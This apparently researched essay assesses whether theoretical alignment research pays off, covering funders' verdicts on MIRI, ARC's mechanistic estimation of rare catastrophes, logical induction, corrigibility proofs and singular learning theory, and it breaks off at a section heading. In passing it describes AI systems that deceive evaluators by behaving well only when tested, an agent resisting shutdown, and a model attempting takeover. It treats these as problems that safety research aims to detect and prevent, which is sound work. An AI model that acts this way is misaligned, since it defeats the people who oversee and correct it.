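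|---|---|---|---|
| One company | 90% | 98% | 19% |
| Three companies, judging separately | 73% | 94% | 16% |
| One disinterested funder | 40% | 90% | 10% |
| Two disinterested funders, judging separately | 16% | 81% | 5% |

If companies neglect theory because of their incentives, their neglect is weak evidence about whether it would work. OpenAI's behaviour fits this. It does little theory itself but pays outsiders to do some because, in its words, "we do not yet know which approaches will prove most durable".

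The judgements of people with no commercial interest matter more. A drop from 20% to 10% halves k, so theory's advantage, which the low estimate puts at four times after the Resolution grant, would shrink to two. Several refusals could reduce it further, but only if the funders judged independently, because a second charity that simply trusts the first one's judgement adds no evidence.

### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

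Open Philanthropy reached the most thorough verdict of this kind in 2016, when it examined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had made agent foundations its main subject in 2013. MIRI submitted five papers and results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. The fifth was about how a computer system can reason reliably about programs like itself.

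Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisers. Two of the advisers reviewed each of the four papers, and Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. Staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

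Most reviewers found the work nontrivial but unimpressive, though one paper stood out as a technical achievement. Open Philanthropy judged the total output to be about what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It concluded that agent foundations had little potential to reduce the risk from AI compared with other research it might support, but called this view "particularly tentative". It gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years it had considered, which would have paid for four to six more researchers.

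The poor marks for output were a judgement on the researchers, and the sample was skewed. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff because it wanted to know what an extra researcher would add. MIRI had also predicted that, without much more time for discussion, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If that was right, the reviews were almost no evidence about its progress, because they would probably have been unfavourable either way. But MIRI's argument would be stronger if it had named another test that it expected to pass.

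Open Philanthropy had asked the eight academics about the pace of progress, so its view of whether the research mattered rested mainly on its own staff and the four advisers. They spent a day discussing it together, so their opinions should count as closer to one verdict than to seven independent ones. Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, was the most optimistic of the advisers.

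The advisers largely agreed that agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years into that period, this conclusion looks stronger because the most capable AI systems are all products of deep learning.

### Dewey's reasons, and the reversal

Dewey (2017) suggested in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* that if agent foundations were very promising, more AI researchers would have become strong advocates of it. He doubted that they were just put off by MIRI's unusual writing style and its distance from universities, because the reviewers had described MIRI's papers accurately and sometimes with admiration. Academics had also taken up other topics that MIRI proposed, such as how to build AI systems that accept correction.

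Dewey was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a major advance in philosophy, even though few professional philosophers had taken it up. He blamed this neglect on social dynamics and poor communication, because the few philosophers he knew of who had studied the work seriously thought well of it. But he knew of no comparable group of AI researchers who vouched for the rest of agent foundations.

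He gave a mature version of the theory about a 20% chance of significantly helping to build aligned AI if researchers did little other alignment work. He lowered this to 10% because he expected methods that learn from human examples and feedback to solve most of the problem. One commenter objected that these methods, which Christiano had championed, might look better only because fewer people had looked for flaws in them. Christiano replied that his proposals were concrete enough to criticise easily, and that he expected most of their known problems to arise in MIRI's approach too.

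Even at 10%, Dewey was keen to fund some of the research, because few others would. So he accepted a version of the neglect argument, but used it to justify keeping MIRI at about its existing size.

Later that year, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. An outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical uncertainty, and Open Philanthropy was less worried that a large grant would look like an endorsement. Its advisers were still sceptical on balance, but the original verdict was not very secure if a single review could help increase the grant this much.

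Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and now does agent foundations research, thinks Open Philanthropy was following prestige. In *What just happened?* (2026), he compares MIRI's $3.75 million with the $30 million OpenAI received in the same year. He also quotes Open Philanthropy's disclosure that its director, Holden Karnofsky, shared a house with Amodei and Christiano, who were both at OpenAI by then. Ngo thinks Dewey deferred to researchers who did not yet take the dangers of advanced AI seriously. This criticism is only partly fair, because Dewey gave the most weight to the four advisers, who did take those dangers seriously. But the disclosure makes it harder to treat Open Philanthropy as a wholly disinterested funder.

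### MIRI's withdrawal

MIRI itself gave up on agent foundations in 2024. According to MIRI (2024), Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results "within the relevant timeframes". MIRI's leaders had founded the team and had reason to want it to succeed, so their pessimism is stronger evidence than an outsider's. The researchers left at the end of June to work independently. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) had already named public communication and policy change as the organisation's new top priority.

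This was mostly a judgement on the time left. MIRI praised the team's work when it announced the split, and a MIRI employee later called the team "a slam dunk at the time". In a late 2023 poll that most of MIRI's researchers answered, the median estimate was that AI would match human abilities in general in nine years. However, MIRI's strategy update from around then also reported that Soares and Yudkowsky believed people should not attempt technical alignment at all with their present intelligence, and should first find ways to make themselves smarter. If they are right, alignment theory is too hard for people today, as well as too slow for the time left.

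The same update quoted Soares as saying that a research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". That push was a separate, engineering-heavy programme, so its failure is weak evidence against agent foundations.

A commenter on the update thought MIRI was giving up too early. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried to find original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists in the late nineteenth century likewise spent decades looking for the ether, the medium they thought carried light, until Einstein developed a theory that didn't need it. If an effort this small had only a 10% chance of succeeding on a tractable line of research, then by Bayes' rule its failure would lower a 20% probability that the line is tractable to about 18%.

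Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, made the same point about alignment as a whole in 2023. He argued that the effort up to then would not have been enough to build GPT-4, so its failure to solve alignment showed almost nothing. But he was "really skeptical" that abstract work on decision theory would help, and he had similar doubts about ARC's mathematics, because nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments and intuition. He considered alignment a solvable problem in machine learning, though he was glad that somebody was trying the other approaches.

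### A verdict in favour

Coefficient Giving's 2026 grant to Resolution is the largest piece of evidence against treating neglect as a sign that the research is unpromising. Coefficient Giving has promised up to $160 million to Resolution, which is devoted largely to theory. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes the grant as the funder's biggest AI safety grant ever. The same funder, when it was called Open Philanthropy, turned down a $3 million expansion of MIRI.

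A grant from a selective funder can be stronger evidence than a rejection. The hypothetical charity would fund 60% of tractable lines and 10% of intractable ones, so a grant from it would raise the chance that a line is tractable from 20% to 60%. If it had so much money that it funded 40% of the intractable lines instead of 10%, a grant would raise the chance only to 27%. Coefficient Giving has a great deal of money and took only six weeks to decide, so a grant from it may be weaker evidence.

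The grant also does not reverse the 2016 verdict, because the research and the people are largely different. The published reasons for the grant come from Resolution and are mainly about timing. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* argues that AI systems have only now become good enough to make real progress on theory. This could be true even if the same work was a poor investment in 2016, when people had to do all of it by hand.

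Agent foundations has benefited too. Resolution has set up a team of five to continue MIRI's research, including Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who wrote about Emmy and the five-and-ten problem. Before that, some former MIRI researchers had struggled to raise money. According to a comment on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, a group that applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several of them received relatively little. The new team is modest about its prospects. Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that its work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and that he would give higher priority to delaying superintelligence. He thinks the same is true of most AI safety research.

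### Theory without trial and error

Aschenbrenner's complaint about method has some historical support. In the discussion of *PSA*, one commenter argued that practically every science and branch of engineering since the eighteenth century has grown by trial and error, guided by a narrow understanding, and that the general theory usually came much later. Another noted that Nicolas Appert invented canning about 50 years before germ theory explained why it worked. AI seems to fit this pattern, since developers have built very capable language models without a theory of intelligence.

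On this view, theorists who cannot test their ideas are likely to go wrong. A computer can check that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but this does not show whether the assumptions describe real AI systems.

General relativity is the standard counterexample. Einstein started in 1907 from the idea that gravity is locally indistinguishable from acceleration, and he had his equations by 1915. Physicists first detected the gravitational waves he predicted in 2015. The critic called this the well-known exception and added that relativity had begun as an attempt to explain puzzling experiments.

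Another commenter proposed, as a test, imagining that experiments had been extremely expensive. He thought engineers could still have built stealth aircraft and the atomic bomb at perhaps 10 to 100 times the cost, but that no realistic budget would have been enough without theory. The critic answered that the hard part of stealth was finding materials that absorb radar, which took plenty of trial and error. The reply was that materials reduce an aircraft's radar signature about tenfold, while its shape, which engineers can work out by calculation, reduces it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

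The stealth example shows how far calculation can go once a good theory exists. But the engineers used a theory of radio waves that physicists had been testing for about a century. Agent foundations has no such theory, and the critic doubts whether anyone can find one without experiments.

Even the steam engine, a favourite example of practice coming before theory, is less clear than it looks. A commenter on Ngo's essay noted that James Watt's improved engine depended on Joseph Black's discovery of latent heat, the energy steam gives up when it condenses. Black was an experimenter, though, so his case supports basic research more than pure theory.

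The danger of experimenting on superhuman AI is a better reason to do theory, and it holds even if theory has a poor record. Engineers could learn from their mistakes because the damage was limited. The explosion that destroyed Alfred Nobel's laboratory, for example, killed five people. An experiment on a misaligned superintelligence might kill everyone, so a commenter on *PSA* preferred an approach that would probably fail to one that could be fatal. Another argued that understanding lets people succeed at the first attempt, since someone who knew about germs would immediately think of boiling the can to preserve food.

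Defenders of experiments reply that researchers can learn from weaker systems first. The value of those lessons depends on whether superhuman systems fail in the same ways. Dewey expected at least some of the important failures to show up early, but he was fairly sure that others would not, such as an AI system pretending to behave well until it is powerful enough to stop.

The lack of feedback is also a much bigger problem for agent foundations than for other kinds of theory. Christiano pointed out in the *PSA* discussion that ARC intends to apply its methods to language models, so it can find out whether they work. Learning theorists can test a prediction by training a small network. In agent foundations, Dewey knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system, and he said that attempts to use one this way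 were the most likely thing to change his mind. Soares replied that the better precedents were Shannon, Turing and Bayes, whose basic theory gave later engineers the right tools. He hoped that developers who understood their systems better would avoid early design choices that are hard to undo, like the way the C programming language stores text, which still causes security flaws after fifty years. He did not expect each theoretical problem to match a particular failure.

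### Motives on both sides

Each side can accuse the other of believing what suits them. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, Ngo accuses researchers inside AI companies of "extremely motivated reasoning". One of his examples is the argument, made at OpenAI, that alignment research needed more capable language models. This argument gave people who worried about AI a reason to help build it faster.

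Theorists also have reasons to overrate their own research. Ngo admits that readers could see his essay as "talking my book", although he says he was dismissive of agent foundations for his first five years in AI safety. Gillen's team acknowledges that it is driven partly by curiosity, and people who love a subject have a reason to hope it will prove important.

Opinions that go against a person's interests are therefore stronger evidence than other opinions. An early contributor to agent foundations, who produced the main result of one of its better-known papers, commented on Ngo's essay that the field has little connection to the AI systems now being developed. He called it "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" and left it to others to decide whether it deserves funding. OpenAI's grant for outside theory is also stronger evidence because the company has a strong incentive to express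 confidence in its own methods.

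## What the theory has delivered so far

The work of theorists outside AI companies is more direct evidence about tractability than the opinions of funders and rival researchers. ARC's work is the easiest to judge, because in 2026 it published a theorem with working code and then offered prizes for improving on it.

### Failures too rare to sample

ARC wants to use a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to work out how often the model will behave catastrophically. The usual method is to run the model on many inputs and count the failures, but this works badly when failures are rare.

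Suppose a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, and its developer runs a million tests. The chance of seeing even one failure is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.001

so 99.9% of the time the developer sees a perfect record. If users then send the model a billion requests a day, it will cause about one catastrophe a day. Statistically, a million clean tests rule out only failure rates above about three in a million, which is 3,000 times the true rate. Training on samples has the same weakness, because a model gets no correction for a failure that never comes up. If the model can also tell a test from real use, more tests may not help at all.

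Knowing how a model works could greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe. *Competing with sampling*, a November 2025 post from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical catastrophe that happens only when three conditions hold at once, each of them on one input in a million. Someone who knew from the model's internals that the conditions were independent could estimate the three probabilities with about 3 million samples in total, then multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Waiting for the catastrophe itself would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

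The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from June 2026, describes the full plan. While a model trains, a second algorithm records the structure that forms in the weights as "advice". An estimator combines this advice with a description of the inputs the model will face and calculates the probability of a catastrophe. The developer then trains the model to lower that probability. Nobody has to understand the advice, which could be as large and unreadable as the network.

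In a comment on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano applied this to a chess program. The estimator should predict how often the program beats a given opponent from a given position, using less computation than playing the games. Its estimate of the chance of winning would drop when the program stopped trying to win, though it would never report that the program was "trying" to lose. Likewise, its estimate of the chance that an investigation would find something horribly wrong should jump when a model began an attempt to take over.

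### The Matching Sampling Principle

ARC's central conjecture is that a method of this kind can always do at least as well as sampling. According to the Matching Sampling Principle, every type of network has an estimator G, and every setting of the network's weights has an explanation π about as long as the weights or shorter. Given π and any tolerance ε, G should meet three conditions:

- G takes about as long as running the network on 1/ε² inputs.
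- (G's estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × (variance of the network's output). This is the error one would expect from averaging 1/ε² samples.
- G is "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces its estimate from how the network works.

With ε = 0.01, for example, G gets as much time as 10,000 runs take and must be as accurate as 10,000 samples. This version has a loophole, because π could contain the answer. ARC closes it by giving the network an extra random input that changes the question. G must do well on average over all the questions, and π is too small to list every answer.

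ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unchecked behaviour resembles checked behaviour. Suppose a network has about a billion possible inputs, and its known structure suggests an average output of zero. G runs the network on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate the average at 1. A mechanistic method would estimate it at a hundred in a billion, keeping the estimate of zero for the untested inputs because there is no known reason for them to give 1 as well. This looks unreasonable if the network always outputs 1, but ARC expects such a regularity to have a cause, which π should contain. The rule makes more sense for a deceptive model, whose good behaviour in tests may be a poor guide to what it does elsewhere.

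An explanation is also useless if nobody can find it, so a stronger version of the conjecture is that finding π takes no longer than training the network did. If so, training with ARC's method would take roughly twice as long.

### A theorem about random networks

ARC has proved a result of this kind for one simple family of networks, multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. The result appears in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). Each neuron in an MLP multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a simple function, usually ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The task is to find the network's average output when its inputs are random numbers from a bell curve.

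For a single neuron, it is easy to calculate the average output without sampling. Suppose a neuron computes 3x + 4y, where x and y are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum is also normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 3² + 4² = 25. After ReLU, the average output is 5/√(2π), or about 2.

The next layer is harder because its inputs depend on one another and no longer follow bell curves. The algorithm tracks statistics that describe a distribution, called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs and calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before. Multiplying by the weights is straightforward, but at the ReLU step the algorithm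 replaces the function with a series of polynomials and drops the later terms. At the end it reads off the average. In a network n neurons wide, tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error roughly proportional to 1/nᴷ.

Wu and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of layers, their method reaches a squared error of ε² in time proportional to n/ε², where n is the network's width. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², so the method's advantage grows with width. The proof requires a fairly small ε and covers polynomial functions, which do not include ReLU, so the evidence for ReLU comes from experiments. In networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10–100 with four. With eight layers, the versions that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling.

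A test on rare events is closer to ARC's purpose. Wu and colleagues made the network output 1 only when a sum passed a threshold. Their method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error of under 30%, using about as much computing power as drawing 5,700 samples. That many samples would include no such event 99% of the time.

But the theorem concerns the average error over networks with random weights. Training produces atypical weights, so an estimator with a small average error could still be badly wrong about the networks that developers build. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a tiny network to copy another. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the weights stop being random as the network learns. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research,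 compares the result to part of the "base case" in a proof by induction. He expects the "inductive step", extending the result to trained networks, to be much more difficult.

### The contest

Depth is a problem even for random networks. In 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd offered $150,000 in prizes for better estimates and allowed any method, including sampling and AI-written code. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best entries in Phase 1, which used 32-layer networks, tended to be variations on sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, reports that the advantage of ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to an unstable 1.3-fold at 32.

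For Phase 2, which closed on 17 October, the organisers halved the depth and quadrupled the width to give cumulant methods a better chance. One entry, described in *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), took three-quarters of its answer from a method that tracks averages and covariances and a quarter from sampling. The mixture did better than either method alone.

The contest cannot refute the Matching Sampling Principle, because there may be a good method for deep networks that nobody has found. The contest is mild evidence that such methods are hard to find. Wu and colleagues say they do not know whether mechanistic methods can match sampling as depth increases, and large language models often have dozens of layers.

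### What ARC cannot yet do

ARC's next problem is understanding the structure that a network has learned. By late 2025 it had made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training had adjusted only the final weights. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

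ARC tests itself on AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks. One of them picks out the second-largest of ten numbers and has 432 parameters, while the largest language models have trillions. In August 2026, Christiano wrote that ARC could not yet explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone.

Real data are also a difficulty, because no formula describes what people will type into a chatbot. ARC thinks it can safely learn about the inputs from samples because the world, unlike a model trained to look good, hasn't been optimised to fool anyone. By June 2026, ARC had spent very little time on the details.

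This difficulty is central to the most detailed criticism of ARC's plans. *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (Hilton, 2025) introduced three posts by David Matolcsi, who had worked at ARC until that January and had become very sceptical of its agenda. Matolcsi pointed out that some of what a network does can't be explained by anything inside it. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, so an explanation of the model has to include this as a brute fact. But an explanation that can include brute facts might also include "the model behaves well when asked to", and then it would miss a model that was only pretending.

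He also doubted that ARC could direct the search for explanations. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting them. A search that rewards deep explanations might use up its time rediscovering gravity and never get to the deception.

Christiano answered in 2026 that ARC now tries to explain everything that happens inside a computation and accepts facts without explanation only if they are about the input data, preferring the simplest ones. It could accept that "Obama" follows "Barack", but not that a model always behaves nicely, because that claim is about as complicated as the model itself. Christiano conceded that the new plan looks much more ambitious. ARC intends to test the distinction between computation and data once it can explain networks in purely computational settings, such as chess.

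The least developed part of the programme is mechanistic anomaly detection, which means noticing when a model gets a good result for an unusual reason. In the vault story, that would mean catching the tampered camera, so this is the part closest to ELK. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and work on it is mostly paused.

Christiano describes ARC's approach as two bets. One is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The other is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, and he gives this less than even odds. The theorem about random MLPs offers little evidence about the second bet, because random networks have hardly any learned structure to explain. AlgZoo is a much better test. In August 2026, Christiano estimated that failure could well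 become clear within 6 to 12 months, so a funder might learn a lot between February and August 2027. In late September, the newest post on the Alignment Research Center blog was still the June overview.

### Logical induction

The best-known theorem in agent foundations is about logical uncertainty, the subject of most of the MIRI papers that Open Philanthropy reviewed in 2016. Standard probability theory doesn't help with this problem because it assumes a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, including the trillionth digit of π. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, treats a reasoner's guesses about mathematics as prices in a betting market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. The market is a "logical inductor" if no trader using a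 reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and his co-authors prove that such a market exists and give an algorithm for computing its prices.

Many guarantees follow from this one condition. Suppose a simple program lists true statements that become increasingly hard to prove. If the market kept pricing them below 90 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, collect a profit of at least 10 cents and repeat this forever. The condition rules that out, so the prices must approach $1 long before anyone proves the statements. If no fast strategy can predict a distant digit of π better than chance, the price of each possible value settles at about 10 cents. A logical inductor also learns what its own current beliefs are and comes to trust its future ones. This matters for an agent like Emmy, who has to reason about herself and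 her successors.

Logical induction has not become an alignment method for several reasons. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and most of its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is. The theorem is about beliefs, so an agent with any goal, good or bad, could use a logical inductor. Logical induction also does not solve the five-and-ten problem. A bet on what would happen if the agent took the five is called off when it takes the ten, so traders have little reason to correct a bad price for an action the agent almost never takes.

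The idea has still been useful to other theorists. *A Mike's-Eye View* explains ARC's notion of probability as the best guess of a "smart but still computationally bounded gambler", who resembles the traders in Garrabrant's market.

### Theorems about accepting correction

A corrigible AI system accepts correction, including being switched off. An agent with a fixed goal usually has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can achieve little once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, shows that an agent's uncertainty about what the user wants can remove this reason.

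Suppose an agent thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the user and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Deferring to a user who knows whether the plan is good is worth 6, because the user stops it if it is bad. If the user makes the wrong choice a fraction e of the time, deferring is worth 6 − 10e, which is worse than going ahead when e exceeds 40%. The argument for obedience weakens as the agent becomes more confident, and an agent that was 99% sure of its plan would stop deferring to anyone who made mistakes more than 1% of the time.

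More recent work tries to make obedience independent of the agent's confidence. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an agent five separate goals in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects, and doing its task. Nayebi proves a limit on the chance that the agent violates the safety goals over many steps, even if it has learned each goal slightly wrong and plans imperfectly. He also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an agent that somebody has tampered with will ever stop being corrigible.

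Elliott Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) describes an agent that has preferences between two ways of spending an hour, but none between working for one hour and working for two. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent ignores how its actions affect when it will be shut down. It then has no reason to give up even a little to delay shutdown. He and his colleagues have trained simple agents in small simulated worlds to behave roughly like this.

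These proofs all assume an agent whose preferences have a known form. Nobody can yet read a deep network's preferences from its weights or be sure that training has instilled the intended ones. A developer who wanted to use Nayebi's five goals would first have to solve much of the problem that ARC and the learning theorists are working on.

### Singular learning theory

Learning theory has been tested on larger models. Singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, starts from the fact that many different settings of a network's weights produce the same behaviour. Roughly speaking, the more ways there are to produce a behaviour, the simpler it is and the lower its learning coefficient, λ. The local learning coefficient, one of the quantities that interest AISI, is the value of λ near a particular trained network. An ideal Bayesian learner, which weighs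 every possible setting of the weights against the data, favours solutions with a low value of

nL + λ ln n

where n is the number of training examples and L is the average error on them.

Suppose a crude solution has an average error 0.01 higher than a precise one, but its λ is lower by 10. The learner favours the crude solution while 0.01n is less than 10 ln n, and switches to the precise one at about 9,100 examples. The theory therefore predicts that learning can happen in stages, with fairly sudden changes from one kind of solution to another. For safety, the hope is that researchers could predict such changes, or at least detect them when they happen, before they show up in a model's behaviour.

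In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), Jesse Hoogland and colleagues looked for stages of this kind in a language model with about 3 million parameters. Changes in the estimated coefficient divided training into stages that matched changes in what the model had learned, such as common word pairs and, later, how to continue repeated patterns. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), one of the largest tests, used Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and found that the coefficient closely tracked how far one could compress a model before its performance suffered.

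This is good evidence that the coefficient measures something real in fairly large models. It is weaker evidence that the theory can predict the result of a new training run, since companies train by gradient descent and the theorems describe a Bayesian learner. A single measure of complexity also cannot show whether a network has become a direct translator or a human simulator, and the simulator might well be simpler.

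### Proofs, tools and adoption

ARC has also tried its ideas on trained language models. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton describes experiments in which methods that used a model's internals beat naive sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs, though another sampling technique beat both. ARC then moved to the simpler setting of random MLPs. The table sorts the main results by how far they have progressed.

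| Result | Proved mathematics | Use on trained models | Adopted by a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC's estimation methods | For wide networks with random weights | Small experiments | No public sign |
| Logical induction | Yes, mostly in the long run | None | No |
| Corrigibility | For agents with preferences of a known form | Simple agents in small simulated worlds | No public sign |
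| Singular learning theory | For Bayesian learners | Measurements on models with up to 6.9 billion parameters | No public sign |

The ARC work that developers adopted came from a separate team, which tested models for dangerous abilities and later became the nonprofit METR. The team could test a finished model without a new theory of how it worked.

Developers may still come to need what ARC is trying to build. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It did so partly because it worries that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. A method that could estimate dangerous behaviour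 from the weights would address that worry directly. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano had joined the board of OpenAI, a possible user of such a method, by November 2026. But ARC does not yet have a method that OpenAI could apply to a trained frontier model.

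## Whether slow research can pay off in time

If very capable AI is only a few years away, research that needs decades of human effort looks worthless, no matter how few people are doing it. One estimate in *Broad timelines*, an EA Forum post, gives about a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five.

That estimate also leaves a 50% chance of more time. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighing each scenario by its probability and by how much good one's work would do in it. Strategies that pay off slowly do the most good if AI arrives late, and some lose value if delayed. Forethought expects that if AI arrives by 2027, there will be too few trained people for a large budget to hire. It therefore thinks experienced researchers should probably concentrate on that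 scenario, while funders can do more good in one where AI arrives around 2035. This gives funders more reason to support slow theory than researchers have to work on it.

### Unfinished theory as a starting point for AI

Vladimir_Nesov argued in 2025 that long-horizon research is worth doing even if powerful AI is sure to arrive soon. AI systems may end up doing most alignment research, and people could direct them to continue a partly worked-out theory. Without such theories, people would have to rely more on the AI systems' own judgement about what to work on. Nesov thought the argument applied especially to agent foundations, because interpretability and control might be useful soon anyway.

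The value of a head start depends on what AI speeds up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theory needs 40 more years of work by the people now studying it, and that in three years AI arrives that does the same work 50 times as fast. If the researchers do nothing until then, AI finishes the theory in 292 days. If they work for all three years, AI finishes it in 270 days, 22 days sooner.

Now suppose that four of the 40 years go to finding the right definitions, and that AI is only twice as fast as people at this. Starting from nothing, AI needs two years for the definitions and about nine months for the rest. If people have already spent three years on the definitions, AI can finish them in six months, and the theory is ready a year and a half earlier. Nesov's argument is therefore strongest for the work AI is worst at, and for ideas that nobody would otherwise tell it to pursue.

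Nikola Jurkovic replied that AI workers will probably pursue a line of research only if the leaders of AI companies respect it or defer to AI systems that do. Otherwise, the early work will be wasted. He wanted theorists to put more effort into building credibility and a widely accepted account of how their research would help. He also suggested postponing projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering easy.

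John Wentworth answered that company leaders would hardly matter, because no company was far ahead and outsiders could use a nearly leading model for whatever research they liked as long as one company sold access to it. He thought theorists should learn to use AI researchers well instead of trying to persuade executives.

Lucas Teixeira objected that the companies have the computing power. He expected that once AI can do research, they would use more of that power for their own projects than they sold to the public. Finishing alignment theory sooner would not help if dangerous AI still arrived first. Wentworth doubted both that every company would stop selling to the public and that a shortage of computing power would hold back alignment research.

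Another commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, agreed that a half-finished paper on decision theory is better than nothing, but guessed that short timelines make such research about a tenth as useful. The research also takes time away from policy work and monitoring existing models, and if the theory is wrong, it could lead future AI systems in the wrong direction. He suspected that theorists liked Nesov's argument partly because it justified what they were already doing.

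A tenfold loss would more than cancel theory's roughly four- to eightfold advantage over iterative alignment after the first $108 million for Resolution. But the loss applies only if AI arrives soon. If the chance of that is 50%, the research keeps 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 55% of its expected value, leaving a two- to fourfold advantage. Davidmanheim, who agreed with Nesov, complained that people often treat the scenario they consider most likely as if it were certain.

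### Who can use the strongest models

Thane Ruthenis described in the same discussion how outsiders might lose access. Once their best models became very useful for cyberattacks, companies might stop selling them to the public or sell them only to vetted customers. If progress sped up enough, a model 90 days behind the leader might be as far behind as GPT-2 was behind GPT-4.

Parts of this came true in 2026. Anthropic at first considered its Mythos-class models too dangerous to release because they were so good at finding software flaws, and it put a safeguarded version, Claude Fable 5, on general sale only in June. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic also secretly weakened the model's answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building infrastructure to train large models. Anthropic expected this to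 affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers protested, it apologised and made the restriction visible. According to the current Anthropic system card, an older type of model, Opus, handles such requests.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* objects that the line between developing frontier models and doing technical alignment research is unclear. Someone working on Löb's theorem would probably never notice the restriction, but a learning theorist who wants help with training runs might.

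Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. The government lifted the restrictions 18 days later. It had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

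By September, Anthropic was selling Fable 5.1 to everyone but offering Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The UK's AISI had tested Anthropic's earlier models before release but did not get to test Mythos 5.1, according to Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026).

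So far, Wentworth has mostly been right. For most of the year, outsiders could buy a model close to the best, and Anthropic's other models remained available during the June suspension. Losing a model for 18 days does little harm to research that takes years. A similar ban in the last months before superhuman AI could do much more harm, since that is when Nesov expects AI systems to take over the theoretical work. Working inside a company would not always protect a researcher's access, because the June order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

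### Thinking before a crisis

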